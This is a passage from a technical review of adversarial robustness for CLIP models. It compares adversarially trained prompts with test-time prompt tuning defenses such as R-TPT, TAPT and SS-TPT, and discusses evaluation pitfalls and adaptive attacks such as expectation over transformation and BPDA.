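| this is a photo of a [class] | 35.26% | 42.04% |
| Random letters | 37.92% | 44.17% |
| Random digits | 36.58% | 43.35% |

When the attacker uses the usual "a photo of a [class]" instead of the learned prompt, robust accuracy appears 10.5 points higher for shared vectors and 15.0 points higher for separate ones, with the same encoder, learned prompt and number of attack steps. Hiding the prompt would therefore raise the measured gain of APT's shared vectors over hand-written prompts from 14.4 points to about 25. The hidden-prompt figure of 35.3% also overstates robustness, at 1.8 times the 19.7% that remains under AutoAttack when the attacker knows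 the prompt.

Hiding the learned prompt from the attacker also distorts comparisons between defenses. Separate vectors beat shared ones by 2.3 points when the attacker knows the prompt and by 6.8 when the attacker uses "a photo of a [class]". This is probably because separate vectors move the class boundaries further from those of the hand-written prompt, so attacks based on that prompt work less well. A method can therefore look more robust because its prompt is further from the attacker's guess. AdvPT's published results have this weakness, since its attacker did not know the learned prompt.

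A company that keeps its prompt secret does gain some of the extra robustness. But the six texts are poor guesses at that prompt, and a determined attacker could instead train a substitute with APT's public code on a similar dataset. Li and colleagues did not test how well attacks on a substitute would transfer, so the figures of 35% to 38% for shared vectors are an optimistic estimate of what secrecy provides.

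Li and colleagues use the experiment to check for gradient masking. If the learned prompt hid useful gradients, adversarial images computed with another prompt might fool the model more often than those computed with the learned one. Instead, images computed with the learned prompt fooled it far more often, which is good evidence against masking by the prompt. The evidence is weaker for the image encoder, because all seven attacks backpropagate through it. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, is a better check of the encoder.

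### Joint prompts lose more

The available tests of FAP suggest a larger loss than APT's. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* gives AutoAttack results for prompts trained on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested on 11 datasets. Only the ImageNet results concern classes from training. The PGD column comes from the paper's main test after the same kind of training:

| Prompt on a standard ViT-B/32 | PGD, ε = 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
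|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prompt (border and input tokens) | 11.7% | 10.6% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Joint prompt, no link | 22.1% | 13.0% | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| Joint prompt, text-to-image link | 21.9% | 13.0% | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| FAP | 22.9% | 14.0% | 11.1% | 7.0% |

At ε = 1/255, FAP loses 39% of its robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD. APT with shared vectors lost 20%, though on a different encoder and at a larger perturbation budget. Hand-written prompts on FAP's encoder have 1.6% robust accuracy under PGD and presumably at most that under AutoAttack. FAP therefore keeps about three fifths of its gain over them, which falls from 21.3 points to between 12 and 14.

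The visual prompt loses only one point, so FAP's lead over it shrinks from 11.2 points under PGD to 3.3 under AutoAttack. A coarse PGD test could explain some of the general decline. The training attacks took steps of 1/255, as large as the whole budget, and if the PGD test did the same, it could not refine a perturbation. But that step size would also have weakened PGD against the visual prompt. The joint prompts seem to resist PGD in a way that does not carry over to AutoAttack.

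This makes the choice of attacks more important. The paper used only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, on the assumption that adversarial prompt tuning does not rely on masked gradients. Square Attack would have tested that assumption. The figures in the table are upper bounds on robustness, even to the full AutoAttack suite.

The section on encoders gave the main results for joint prompts on a standard encoder only up to 1/255, but FAP was also tested at larger budgets. The paper retrained the prompts for each larger budget in its PGD test, and probably did the same for AutoAttack. At 4/255, FAP keeps 7.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Hand-written prompts on a TeCoA encoder keep 10.3% under PGD, and would keep about 8.5% under AutoAttack if it lowered their ImageNet accuracy by the same proportion as their average over 11 datasets. So at this budget FAP gives a standard encoder some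 protection, but probably no more than TeCoA provides without learned prompts.

### Gains that still need a stronger test

CAPT's results are the most in need of a stronger test. Yang and colleagues define their attack with the learned prompts in place, so its robustness does not appear to depend on the attacker's ignorance. But they used only PGD, with no CW attack or AutoAttack at either budget. With all the training data, the comparison with APT's shared vectors is:

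| Method | Clean, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Surviving share | Clean, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 70.9% | 54.3% | 77% | 54.9% | 24.8% | 45% |
| CAPT | 79.8% | 60.1% | 75% | 78.0% | 45.2% | 58% |

CAPT's correct answers are slightly easier to overturn than APT's at ε = 1/255 but much harder to overturn at 4/255. This reversal could be real, since each budget has its own encoder and trained prompts, but it could also appear if PGD worked badly against CAPT at the larger budget.

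If AutoAttack reduced CAPT's 45.2% robust accuracy by the same proportion as APT's, about 36% would remain. With FAP's larger proportional loss on ImageNet, about 28% would remain. Either rough estimate would put CAPT well ahead of APT's 19.7%. However, the loss could be much larger if there is serious gradient masking, and PGD results alone cannot rule out such masking.

Luo and colleagues tested prompt distillation (APD) against AutoAttack only on the smaller ViT-B/16, so the earlier doubts about their ViT-L/14 results remain. Zhao and colleagues report AutoAttack results for MoAPT, but MoAPT's lead over APT was already small under PGD.

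### Tests by other groups

No independent group seems to have published a re-evaluation of trained prompts under stronger attacks in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from researchers who tested older methods as baselines for their own.

*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares FAP with a newer method, ER-APT, using all four parts of AutoAttack on prompts trained with 16 images per class. This is a harder test than FAP's own paper used. ER-APT is more robust than FAP on 10 of 11 datasets, by 3.29 points on average. This comparison ranks the two methods but doesn't measure how much of either one's gain over hand-written prompts survives.

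*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports a new run of FAP on ImageNet. With 10 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, FAP's robust accuracy was 22.3%, almost the same as the 22.9% in the original paper with 100 steps. The new run confirms the PGD result but does not reveal the weakness that AutoAttack found. FAP was trained separately for each run, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that testing with more PGD steps cannot replace testing with a different attack.

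### A minimum evaluation

These results suggest five requirements for a trained prompt:

1. **The attacker knows the prompt.** The attack should use the learned text vectors, any visual tokens and any router. Results with a hidden prompt can be reported separately as transfer results.
2. **AutoAttack includes all four attacks.** An image should count as robust only if it also survives PGD. A random sample of 5,000 images is enough for a large dataset, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. That is adequate for detecting losses like FAP's, but not for ranking methods that differ by half a point.
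3. **The baselines face the same attacks.** They should include a hand-written prompt and a prompt trained on clean images, both on the same encoder. Otherwise the evaluation cannot show how much of the gain survives or how much of it comes from adversarial training.
4. **The same trained prompt faces growing budgets.** Retraining at each ε answers a different question. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing. If it does not, the attack is broken.
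5. **The results are consistent.** Robust accuracy should not be higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and a transfer attack should not beat a direct one. Either result calls for a new run before anyone compares methods.

APT comes closest to meeting these requirements, but it doesn't report AutoAttack results for a prompt trained on clean images or test one fixed prompt at increasing attack budgets.

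## How does tuning the prompt at test time counter an attack?

Trained prompts often protect new classes worse than a hand-written prompt does. Test-time prompt tuning fits a prompt to each image without a label, so it can work with any list of classes. Standard CLIP encoders classify almost no attacked images correctly, but the best of these methods raise their robust accuracy to between 40% and 50%, according to the methods' own papers. Most of that gain comes from classifying many altered copies of the image and combining the predictions, while tuning the prompt usually adds much less.

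These figures come with a large reservation. In the standard tests, the attacker computes the adversarial image before the defense runs and ignores the copies, the tuning and the final vote. This section calls that a fixed attack, and all its robust accuracies come from fixed attacks. (The next section covers adaptive attacks.)

### TPT: a new prompt for every image

Shu and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022 to help CLIP with images unlike its training data, such as sketches, and not to resist attacks. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, ran it as a baseline for their own defense, with these steps:

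1. Create 63 altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it at random. These copies are called augmented views.
2. Classify the original and the views with the prompt "a photo of a [class]", and keep only the most confident predictions.
3. Average the class probabilities of the kept views, and compute the entropy of this average.
4. Take one gradient step on the four prompt vectors to lower the entropy.
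5. Classify the image with the new prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For class probabilities p_c it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. TPT can therefore use it as a training loss without knowing the right answer. The reasoning is that a suitable prompt should give the same confident answer for every view that still shows the object. Step 2 removes views that don't, such as a crop that contains only background.

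Confidence is unreliable under attack because CLIP often assigns a very high probability to the wrong class. When it does, the adversarial image passes the filter in step 2 and pulls the average towards that class. Lowering the entropy then makes CLIP more confident in the wrong class. Even without this problem, one small step on a text prompt moves the class boundaries only slightly, and Sheng and colleagues point out that the attacked embedding lies far from the correct side. On a standard ViT-B/16, with a fixed PGD attack at ε = 4/255, TPT had 0.0% robust accuracy on all seven datasets with a valid attack, the same as undefended CLIP.

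### Uncertainty and disagreement

TPT's loss combines two quantities that behave differently under attack. Let B be the set of kept views, p^b the prediction for view b, and p̄ the average prediction. Then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}H(p^b)+\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^b,\bar p).$$

The first term is the average uncertainty of the individual views. The second is their average KL divergence from the mean prediction, which measures how much they disagree.

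Suppose one view gives "cat" and "dog" the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its entropy, which is the loss, is 0.693. Each view has an entropy of 0.325 and a divergence of 0.368 from the average, which add up to 0.693. The divergence measures how much the views disagree, and it makes up more than half of the loss. TPT can reduce it by changing either view's prediction to match the other's, and the loss does not depend on which prediction is correct.

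With an attacked image, the wrong view can win even when it is outnumbered. Take an attacked cat picture and two views in which cropping has weakened the perturbation:

| Prediction | Cat | Dog | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked original | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| First augmented view | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| Second augmented view | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.691 |

Two of the three predictions favor "cat", but the average favors "dog" because the prediction for the attacked original is so confident. TPT lowers the entropy of the average by raising the probability of "dog" further. Nearly all of this change occurs in the predictions for the two correct views. Their probabilities are less extreme, so they change about 21 times as much in response to a small change in the class scores.

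If the loss contains only the first term, minimizing it makes the prediction for each view more confident. The prediction for the attacked original is already almost certain, so it contributes little to the gradient. Each of the other two views contributes a gradient towards "cat" about four times as large as the original's gradient towards "dog". If the prompt shifts the scores of all three views by the same amount, the total gradient towards "cat" is about eight times the gradient towards "dog". Changing the loss helps only because the augmented views were already mostly right. If most of them favored "dog", the change would reinforce the mistake.

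### R-TPT: separate entropies and a weighted vote

R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) removes the disagreement term and minimizes the average entropy of the kept views. After tuning the prompt, TPT classifies only the original image, whereas R-TPT classifies the original and all 63 views and takes a weighted vote.

The weights depend on how close each view lies to the others. For view i, with embedding f_i, R-TPT finds the K most similar embeddings N_i and computes the reliability

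$$r_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\in N_i}\cos(f_i,f_k).$$

A softmax turns these reliabilities into weights. The attacked original has a low reliability because the attack has moved it away from its augmented views. A crop that misses the object does too. In the example Sheng and colleagues plot, the attacked original has a weight close to zero. The softmax must include a small temperature that the paper's description leaves out. Without one, a view could count at most 2.7 times as much as another, because reliabilities lie between 0 and 1.

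Sheng and colleagues computed the adversarial images on CLIP before adaptation. They defend this choice on the grounds that real attackers use open-source models and do not know the victim's algorithm. Their tests cover eight datasets, but on FGVC Aircraft the robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy in every row, even for undefended CLIP, so the attack there evidently failed. These are averages over the other seven datasets, in percent:

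| Encoder and fixed PGD attack | Accuracy | Hand-written prompt | TPT | Plain averaging of views | R-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ε = 1/255, 7 steps | clean | 58.5 | 60.6 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| | robust | 0.5 | 1.7 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ε = 4/255, 100 steps | clean | 66.7 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| | robust | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 43.7 |
| ViT-L/14, ε = 4/255, 100 steps | clean | 74.6 | 75.2 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
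| | robust | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.7 | 54.3 |

R-TPT lowers average clean accuracy by at most one point, much less than most trained defenses do. The loss is larger on EuroSAT, where clean accuracy with ViT-B/16 falls from 42.2% to 34.7%. On ImageNet with ResNet50, R-TPT has 60.9% clean accuracy and 47.7% robust accuracy under the fixed attack, compared with 58.2% and 0.1% for undefended CLIP.

### Does the protection come from the prompt or from the views?

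Plain averaging needs no tuning at all, yet it already provides most of R-TPT's robustness. Sheng and colleagues separate the contributions in an ablation on the ResNet50, again with the fixed attack at ε = 1/255. The first two columns include the faulty Aircraft results, which add about two points to the undefended robust accuracy and distort the comparison between the defended versions much less. The other two average ImageNet and four variants of it:

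| Version | Eight datasets: clean | Eight datasets: robust | ImageNet and variants: clean | ImageNet and variants: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53.2% | 2.4% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| Prompt tuning only | 55.2% | 3.6% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain averaging only | 50.6% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Plain averaging and tuning | 53.3% | 44.3% | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Weighted vote only | 51.6% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 33.4% |
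| Weighted vote and tuning (R-TPT) | 53.7% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 35.4% |

Plain averaging accounts for 90% of R-TPT's gain in robust accuracy on the eight datasets and 83% on ImageNet and its variants. With the weighted vote in place, tuning the prompt adds only 1.5 and 2.0 points of robust accuracy, respectively. It adds slightly more to clean accuracy, 2.1 and 2.3 points, which offsets most or all of the loss caused by the vote.

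The ablation doesn't test the change of loss that the entropy identity motivates, because the table has no pair of rows that compares TPT's loss with R-TPT's under the same vote. The "prompt tuning only" row probably uses TPT's loss, since its figures are identical to those Sheng and colleagues report for TPT. The argument for dropping the disagreement term is sound in the three-view example, but dropping it can't change accuracy by more than the few points that tuning adds.

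#### Why altered copies are so effective

PGD computes a perturbation value for each pixel of one particular image. Cropping and resizing shift and blend those values, so the perturbation loses much of its effect, while the object in the image stays recognizable. Random resizing worked well in the earlier tests of AdvPT, presumably for the same reason. Blurring also helps. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, on a standard ViT-B/16. Under a fixed 10-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255, the filter raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 0.0% to 30.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 63.9% to 58.1%.

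The views also help an encoder that is already robust, but by less. On a TeCoA ViT-B/32, with a fixed attack at ε = 4/255, Sheng and colleagues obtained these averages over the same seven datasets:

| Method on the TeCoA encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 37.3% | 14.0% |
| TPT | 36.4% | 18.6% |
| Plain averaging of views | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| R-TPT | 34.5% | 23.9% |

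R-TPT's robust accuracy is about 20 points lower on the TeCoA encoder than on the standard ViT-B/16. One reason is that TeCoA classifies far fewer clean images correctly. R-TPT's ratio of robust to clean accuracy is 69% on the TeCoA encoder and 66% on the ViT-B/16, so the lower clean accuracy could explain the whole gap.

TPT adds 4.6 points on this encoder, compared with none on the standard ViT-B/16. Trained text prompts likewise needed a robust encoder.

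### TAPT: visual prompts and stored statistics

R-TPT tunes only text, so it cannot change the attacked image's embedding. *TAPT* (test-time adversarial prompt tuning; Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes visual tokens for each image, with or without text vectors. In advance, the defender trains one set of prompts on adversarial ImageNet images and another on clean ones. The defender then runs ImageNet through the encoder with each set and stores the mean μ and variance σ² of the embeddings at every layer.

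For each incoming image, TAPT then does the following:

1. Load the adversarially trained prompts.
2. Create 63 views with random crops and flips, and keep the most confident 10% of the 64 images.
3. Compute the entropy of their average prediction, as in TPT.
4. Compute the mean and variance of their embeddings at each layer, and measure the distance from the stored values.
5. Take one gradient step on the prompts, classify the image, and reset the prompts.

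The loss adds the distances to the entropy:

$$H(\bar p)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{adv}}+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{clean}},\qquad D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\|\mu_l-\mu_l^{\mathrm{stored}}\|_1+\|\sigma_l^2-\sigma_l^{2,\mathrm{stored}}\|_1\Big)$$

Here L is the number of layers, D_adv uses the statistics stored with the adversarially trained prompts, D_clean uses those stored with the clean-trained prompts, and α is 0.5. An attack shifts the embeddings away from their usual range, and these terms are meant to bring them back. The stored statistics are a crude target, because the mean over ImageNet represents no particular object and six views of one image vary much less than a whole dataset. Matching them exactly would erase the differences between a cat and a dog, so the method depends on taking only a small step towards them.

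#### Results

Wang and colleagues compare TAPT with the same kinds of prompt trained on ImageNet and then left fixed. Adding the gains they report to the accuracy of the fixed prompts gives these averages over 11 datasets, for AutoAttack at ε = 1/255 on standard encoders. For TAPT, this is a fixed attack, since the attacker perturbs the image before the tuning:

| Prompt | ViT-B/16: trained and fixed | ViT-B/16: TAPT | ViT-B/32: trained and fixed | ViT-B/32: TAPT |
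|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 16.3% | 48.9% | 10.5% | 44.6% |
| Joint, linked | 15.6% | 41.5% | 11.1% | 42.5% |
| Joint, no link | 17.2% | 53.8% | 11.0% | 49.0% |

With unlinked joint prompts on ViT-B/16, average clean accuracy also rises by 10.4 points over the fixed prompts. It reaches 65.8% on ImageNet.

These are very large gains for a single gradient step, and they may come partly from the attack being fixed before TAPT changes its prompts. The attacker therefore has the wrong prompt, which also made APT look more robust than it was. TAPT changes visual tokens as well. Changing the prompts at random by the same amount would be a useful control.

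The results also fail one of the consistency checks from the previous section. On Caltech101, with unlinked joint prompts on ViT-B/16, the fixed prompt has 65.3% robust accuracy under PGD and 57.1% under the stronger AutoAttack. TAPT has 79.0% under PGD and 80.3% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack is evidently no stronger than PGD against the tuned prompt.

Kim and Um (2026), in *SS-TPT*, tested how much TAPT depends on its training in advance. They ran it on a standard ViT-B/16 without the adversarially trained starting prompts, using 15 views and a fixed PGD attack at ε = 4/255. Averaged over ten datasets, TAPT had 62.8% clean accuracy and 11.4% robust accuracy, compared with robust accuracies of 0.0% for TPT and 20.0% for plain averaging. Tuning visual tokens therefore provides some protection by itself, but much less than the main results suggest. The attack budget was also four times as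 large as in the table above, so the two tests don't show how much of the difference came from each change.

#### Why the prompt needs resetting

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the tuned prompt for several images in a row. Resetting it after every 32 images instead of every image raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.9% to 51.6%, but lowered the average on the ten other datasets from 47.9% to 44.5%. Without any resets, robust accuracy fell to 0.5% on ImageNet and 3.8% on the others. They recommend resetting the prompt after every image because an attacker could otherwise corrupt it gradually with a series of images. A simpler reason is that the prompt deteriorated in their tests even though no one was targeting it.

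### SS-TPT: fewer views, chosen more carefully

Creating and encoding 63 views for every image is slow, but with only a few views, a single bad one has more influence on the tuning and the vote. SS-TPT (stability and suitability-guided test-time prompt tuning) scores each view's quality so that about 15 views are enough.

The score has two parts:

- **Stability** is high if the prediction barely changes under a mild alteration, such as a rotation of up to 5 degrees with some blur or noise. Adversarial images tend to fail this test, because their wrong predictions depend on exact pixel values.
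- **Suitability** is high if the view's embedding lies close to those of the other views. It serves the same purpose as reliability in R-TPT.

Kim and Um rescale stability and suitability to the range from 0 to 1, then combine them into a score Z_i with weights of 0.6 for stability and 0.4 for suitability. A softmax over the scores with temperature 0.25 gives the weights w_i. If an attacked original scores 0 and each of 15 views scores 0.6, the original gets 0.6% of the total weight, compared with 6.25% under equal weighting.

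SS-TPT brings back the disagreement term that R-TPT removed, in a different form. Each of the three most confident views is compared with a weighted average of the other predictions, p̂, which leaves out the view itself. With B as the set of these views, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\Big[H(p^i)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^i,\hat p^{(-i)})\Big].$$

In TPT, an adversarial image with a confident prediction could pull the other views' predictions towards its own. Here the adversarial image has almost no weight in the average, so the views with higher scores pull its prediction towards theirs. After one gradient step, a vote over all 16 images uses the same weights.

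#### How many views does it need?

Combining the results of both groups shows where SS-TPT helps. These are robust accuracies on the ResNet50, averaged over the seven datasets used for R-TPT above, with the fixed PGD attack at ε = 1/255:

| Method | 1 augmented view | 15 augmented views | 63 augmented views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.2% | 36.7% | 44.8% |
| R-TPT | 11.2% | 42.8% | 49.9% |
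| SS-TPT | 27.8% | 49.6% | 50.4% |

With 63 views, SS-TPT is hardly any better than R-TPT. Its advantage is that it loses less than a point when the number of views falls to 15. With one view, it mostly chooses between two images. The distance between them is the same for both, so suitability cannot separate them, and the more stable image gets about 92% of the vote.

How much robust accuracy R-TPT loses with fewer views depends on the encoder. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, Sheng and colleagues found that going from 64 images to 16 lowered it from 41.0% to 40.0%. These figures match their results for a ViT-B/32 at ε = 4/255. With a ResNet50 on the same dataset, R-TPT's robust accuracy was 50.9% with 63 views in their test and 40.5% with 15 views in Kim and Um's.

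SS-TPT's lead at 15 views also varies. These are Kim and Um's averages over ten datasets, all with fixed PGD attacks:

| Encoder and budget | Accuracy | Hand-written prompt | TPT | Plain averaging | R-TPT | SS-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ε = 1/255 | clean | 55.8% | 57.0% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| | robust | 0.8% | 1.2% | 34.2% | 40.4% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ε = 4/255 | clean | 63.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
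| | robust | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| TeCoA ViT-B/32, ε = 4/255 | clean | 32.3% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 27.9% | 28.1% |
| | robust | 11.6% | 14.3% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.1% |

The method beats R-TPT by 6.4 points on the ResNet50, 2.0 on the ViT-B/16 and 0.6 on the TeCoA encoder. Most of the ablations use the ResNet50, where this margin is largest.

#### What each part adds

With few views, tuning the prompt seems to matter more. Kim and Um's ablation on the ResNet50, with 15 views and the same fixed attack, starts from a version without either score. What remains is presumably R-TPT's entropy loss and an equal vote:

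| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no tuning | 53.2% | 34.2% |
| Tuning without scores, equal vote | 53.8% | 40.8% |
| Scores used only in the loss | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| Scores used only in the vote | 54.2% | 45.5% |
| Scores used in both (SS-TPT) | 55.1% | 46.8% |

Tuning without scores appears to add 6.6 points to plain averaging, about twice as much as in the ablation of R-TPT with 63 views. Some of this gain may come from the baseline, which Kim and Um's appendix describes as averaging logits. A very confident adversarial image can outweigh more views in an average of logits than in an average of probabilities. The weighted vote then adds 4.7 points, and restoring the disagreement term adds 1.3. Plain averaging still accounts for nearly three quarters of SS-TPT's gain over undefended CLIP.

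Kim and Um also tried other references for the disagreement term on Caltech101. The most confident view gave the worst results of the six options, below even a view chosen at random. This supports the explanation for TPT's failure, since the most confident view is often the attacked one.

### Time per image

A prompt trained beforehand adds almost nothing to the cost of classifying an image. Test-time tuning repeats its work for every image, attacked or not. Kim and Um measured these times with a ResNet50 on an A100 GPU, processing Caltech101 images one at a time. The last column gives the robust accuracy on the same dataset, with the fixed attack at ε = 1/255:

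| Method | Augmented views | Time per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defense | none | 0.43 s | 5.2% |
| Plain averaging | 63 | 1.38 s | 74.8% |
| TPT | 63 | 1.45 s | 7.0% |
| R-TPT | 63 | 1.67 s | 79.8% |
| SS-TPT | 15 | 0.74 s | 81.0% |

Plain averaging takes 0.95 of the 1.24 seconds that R-TPT adds to CLIP, so processing the views takes much longer than tuning the prompt. SS-TPT saves time by using fewer views. It uses as much memory as R-TPT at 15 views, about 2.4 GB compared with 0.9 GB for CLIP alone.

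How much slower R-TPT is than undefended CLIP depends heavily on the measurement. R-TPT takes about four times as long as CLIP in this test, but 52 times as long in *Backdoor as Probe*, which reports 176 milliseconds for R-TPT and 3.4 for CLIP on an RTX 4090 GPU. The 0.43 seconds for a single CLIP pass in this test probably includes much work other than running the model. A service that classifies millions of images should expect a slowdown closer to the larger figure.

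Sheng and colleagues report that R-TPT takes 0.58 seconds with 64 images and 0.20 seconds with 16, on an older RTX 3090. Wang and colleagues report only the time that TAPT adds with 64 images, which on an A100 is 0.095 seconds with visual prompts and about 0.17 seconds with joint prompts.

### Test-time defenses that leave the prompt alone

If most of the protection comes from the views, a defense might not need prompt tuning. Several methods change the image or the encoder instead. Test-time counterattack (TTC), the defense by Xing and colleagues mentioned at the start, adds its own small perturbation to the image to push the embedding away from where the attack left it. *Backdoor as Probe* proposes BaP, which edits one layer of the image encoder so that attacked images produce an unusually strong signal. BaP then corrects only the images with a strong signal, also by adding a small perturbation.

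The paper compares these methods with R-TPT on a standard ViT-B/16, using PGD with 10 steps at ε = 1/255. It tests an attack that tries to evade BaP's detector separately, so these are results for attacks that do not anticipate the correction:

| Defense | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: robust | 16 datasets: robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3 ms |
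| R-TPT | 66.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 176 ms |
| BaP | 60.3% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 31 ms |
| Low-pass filter | 58.1% | 30.5% | 34.5% | not reported |
| TTC | 40.9% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 34 ms |
| Averaging transformed copies (TTE) | 66.2% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 5 ms |

R-TPT has the highest clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet, and its robust accuracy is 23 points higher than TTC's. Across all 16 datasets, BaP's robust accuracy is one point higher than R-TPT's, and BaP is almost six times faster. Its average time is based on half of the images being attacked. BaP takes about 4 milliseconds for a clean image and 57 for an attacked one, so it would be even faster in a service where attacks are rare.

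At the larger budget of ε = 4/255, R-TPT is more robust than BaP and TTC on difficult classes. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy on fine-grained datasets such as flowers and cars is 42.8%, compared with 17.4% for BaP and 0.0% for TTC. On general-object datasets, BaP has the highest robust accuracy at 35.3%, followed by R-TPT at 28.4% and TTC at 0.6%.

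## Does test-time tuning survive an attacker who plans for it?

Test-time tuning probably protects much less against an attacker who plans for it than the standard results suggest, but hardly anyone has checked. The papers that introduced TAPT and R-TPT contain no attack on the full procedure. The SS-TPT paper does include one, which lowered the defense's robust accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Three related defenses, which correct the image or its embedding instead of tuning the prompt, lost between 61% and 93% of their robust accuracy to attackers who planned for them.

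### What each attacker optimizes

Let D(z; r) be the class probabilities that a whole defense produces for an image z, where r stands for its random choices, such as where to crop. The fixed attack of the previous section ignores D and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

An adaptive attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_r\Big[L\big(D(x+\delta;\,r),\,y\big)\Big].$$

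In both cases, the defense runs on the finished image. But the fixed attacker optimizes the image against a different classifier from the one that makes the decision, so the attack succeeds only to the extent that it transfers between them.

The TAPT paper calls its threat model white-box, which could mislead readers. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows CLIP's architecture and weights and perturbs the image before inference, but they describe no attack that passes through the tuning step. Sheng and colleagues assume an attacker who has CLIP and knows nothing about R-TPT. Kim and Um use the same protocol for SS-TPT's main results and add one white-box test of the whole procedure.

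Sheng and colleagues' tables illustrate how much it can matter which model the adversarial images are computed on. They include a TeCoA ViT-B/32 with hand-written prompts and no test-time defense. Over the seven datasets with a valid attack, its clean accuracy is 37.3%. At ε = 4/255, its robust accuracy is 14.0% in one table and 35.9% in another. The second table apparently uses images computed on standard CLIP, which would explain why they barely reduce the encoder's accuracy. R-TPT on a standard ViT-B/32 reaches 39.1% in the same table. The paper has no result for R-TPT against images computed on R-TPT itself.

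### Getting around gradient masking

Gradient masking looks like robustness because PGD fails even though adversarial images still exist. A test-time defense can accidentally cause it by making the gradient zero, noisy or misleading, and evaluators have a standard remedy for each of these problems.

Random augmentation makes the gradient noisy. Every run of R-TPT alters the image differently, so the gradient from one run partly reflects the luck of the draw. The evaluator averages over n draws:

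$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta\,L\big(D(x+\delta;\,r_i),\,y\big)$$

An attacker can plan for random changes to an image by averaging the attack's gradient over n random draws of those changes. The random error in this average falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced this technique, called expectation over transformation, to make adversarial images that still work after changes such as rotation and rescaling. It threatens R-TPT, which gets most of its robustness from averaging over altered copies of the image.

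Other steps have no useful derivative, typically because they contain a yes-or-no rule. The defense in *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects an image's embedding only if a score τ exceeds 0.85. A tiny change to the image almost never moves τ across that threshold, so the rule's derivative is zero nearly everywhere and gives PGD no direction for switching the correction on or off. In their adaptive attack, Su and Balogh replace the rule with the smooth function σ(40(τ − 0.85)), where σ is the sigmoid. This function rises from 0.12 at τ = 0.80 to 0.88 at τ = 0.90, so the attacker can follow its gradient. A more general method is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), in which the attacker runs the real step to compute the prediction but uses the gradient of a smooth substitute when working backwards.

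Prompt tuning adds an inner optimization. The tuned prompt v* depends on the image, because the defense computes it from the image. With one gradient step of size η on an unlabeled loss H, it is

$$v^*(z)=v_0-\eta\,\nabla_v H(z,v_0),$$

and the attacker's full gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dz}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}+\Big(\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v^*},\qquad \frac{\partial v^*}{\partial z}=-\eta\,\nabla_z\nabla_v H(z,v_0).$$

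The term ∂L/∂z is computed with the tuned prompt held constant. The other term accounts for the attacker's influence on the tuning and requires second derivatives. Standard software can compute these for a single step, but doing so takes extra memory. To reduce computation, an attacker can run the tuning, hold v* constant for one PGD step, and then run the tuning again on the new image.

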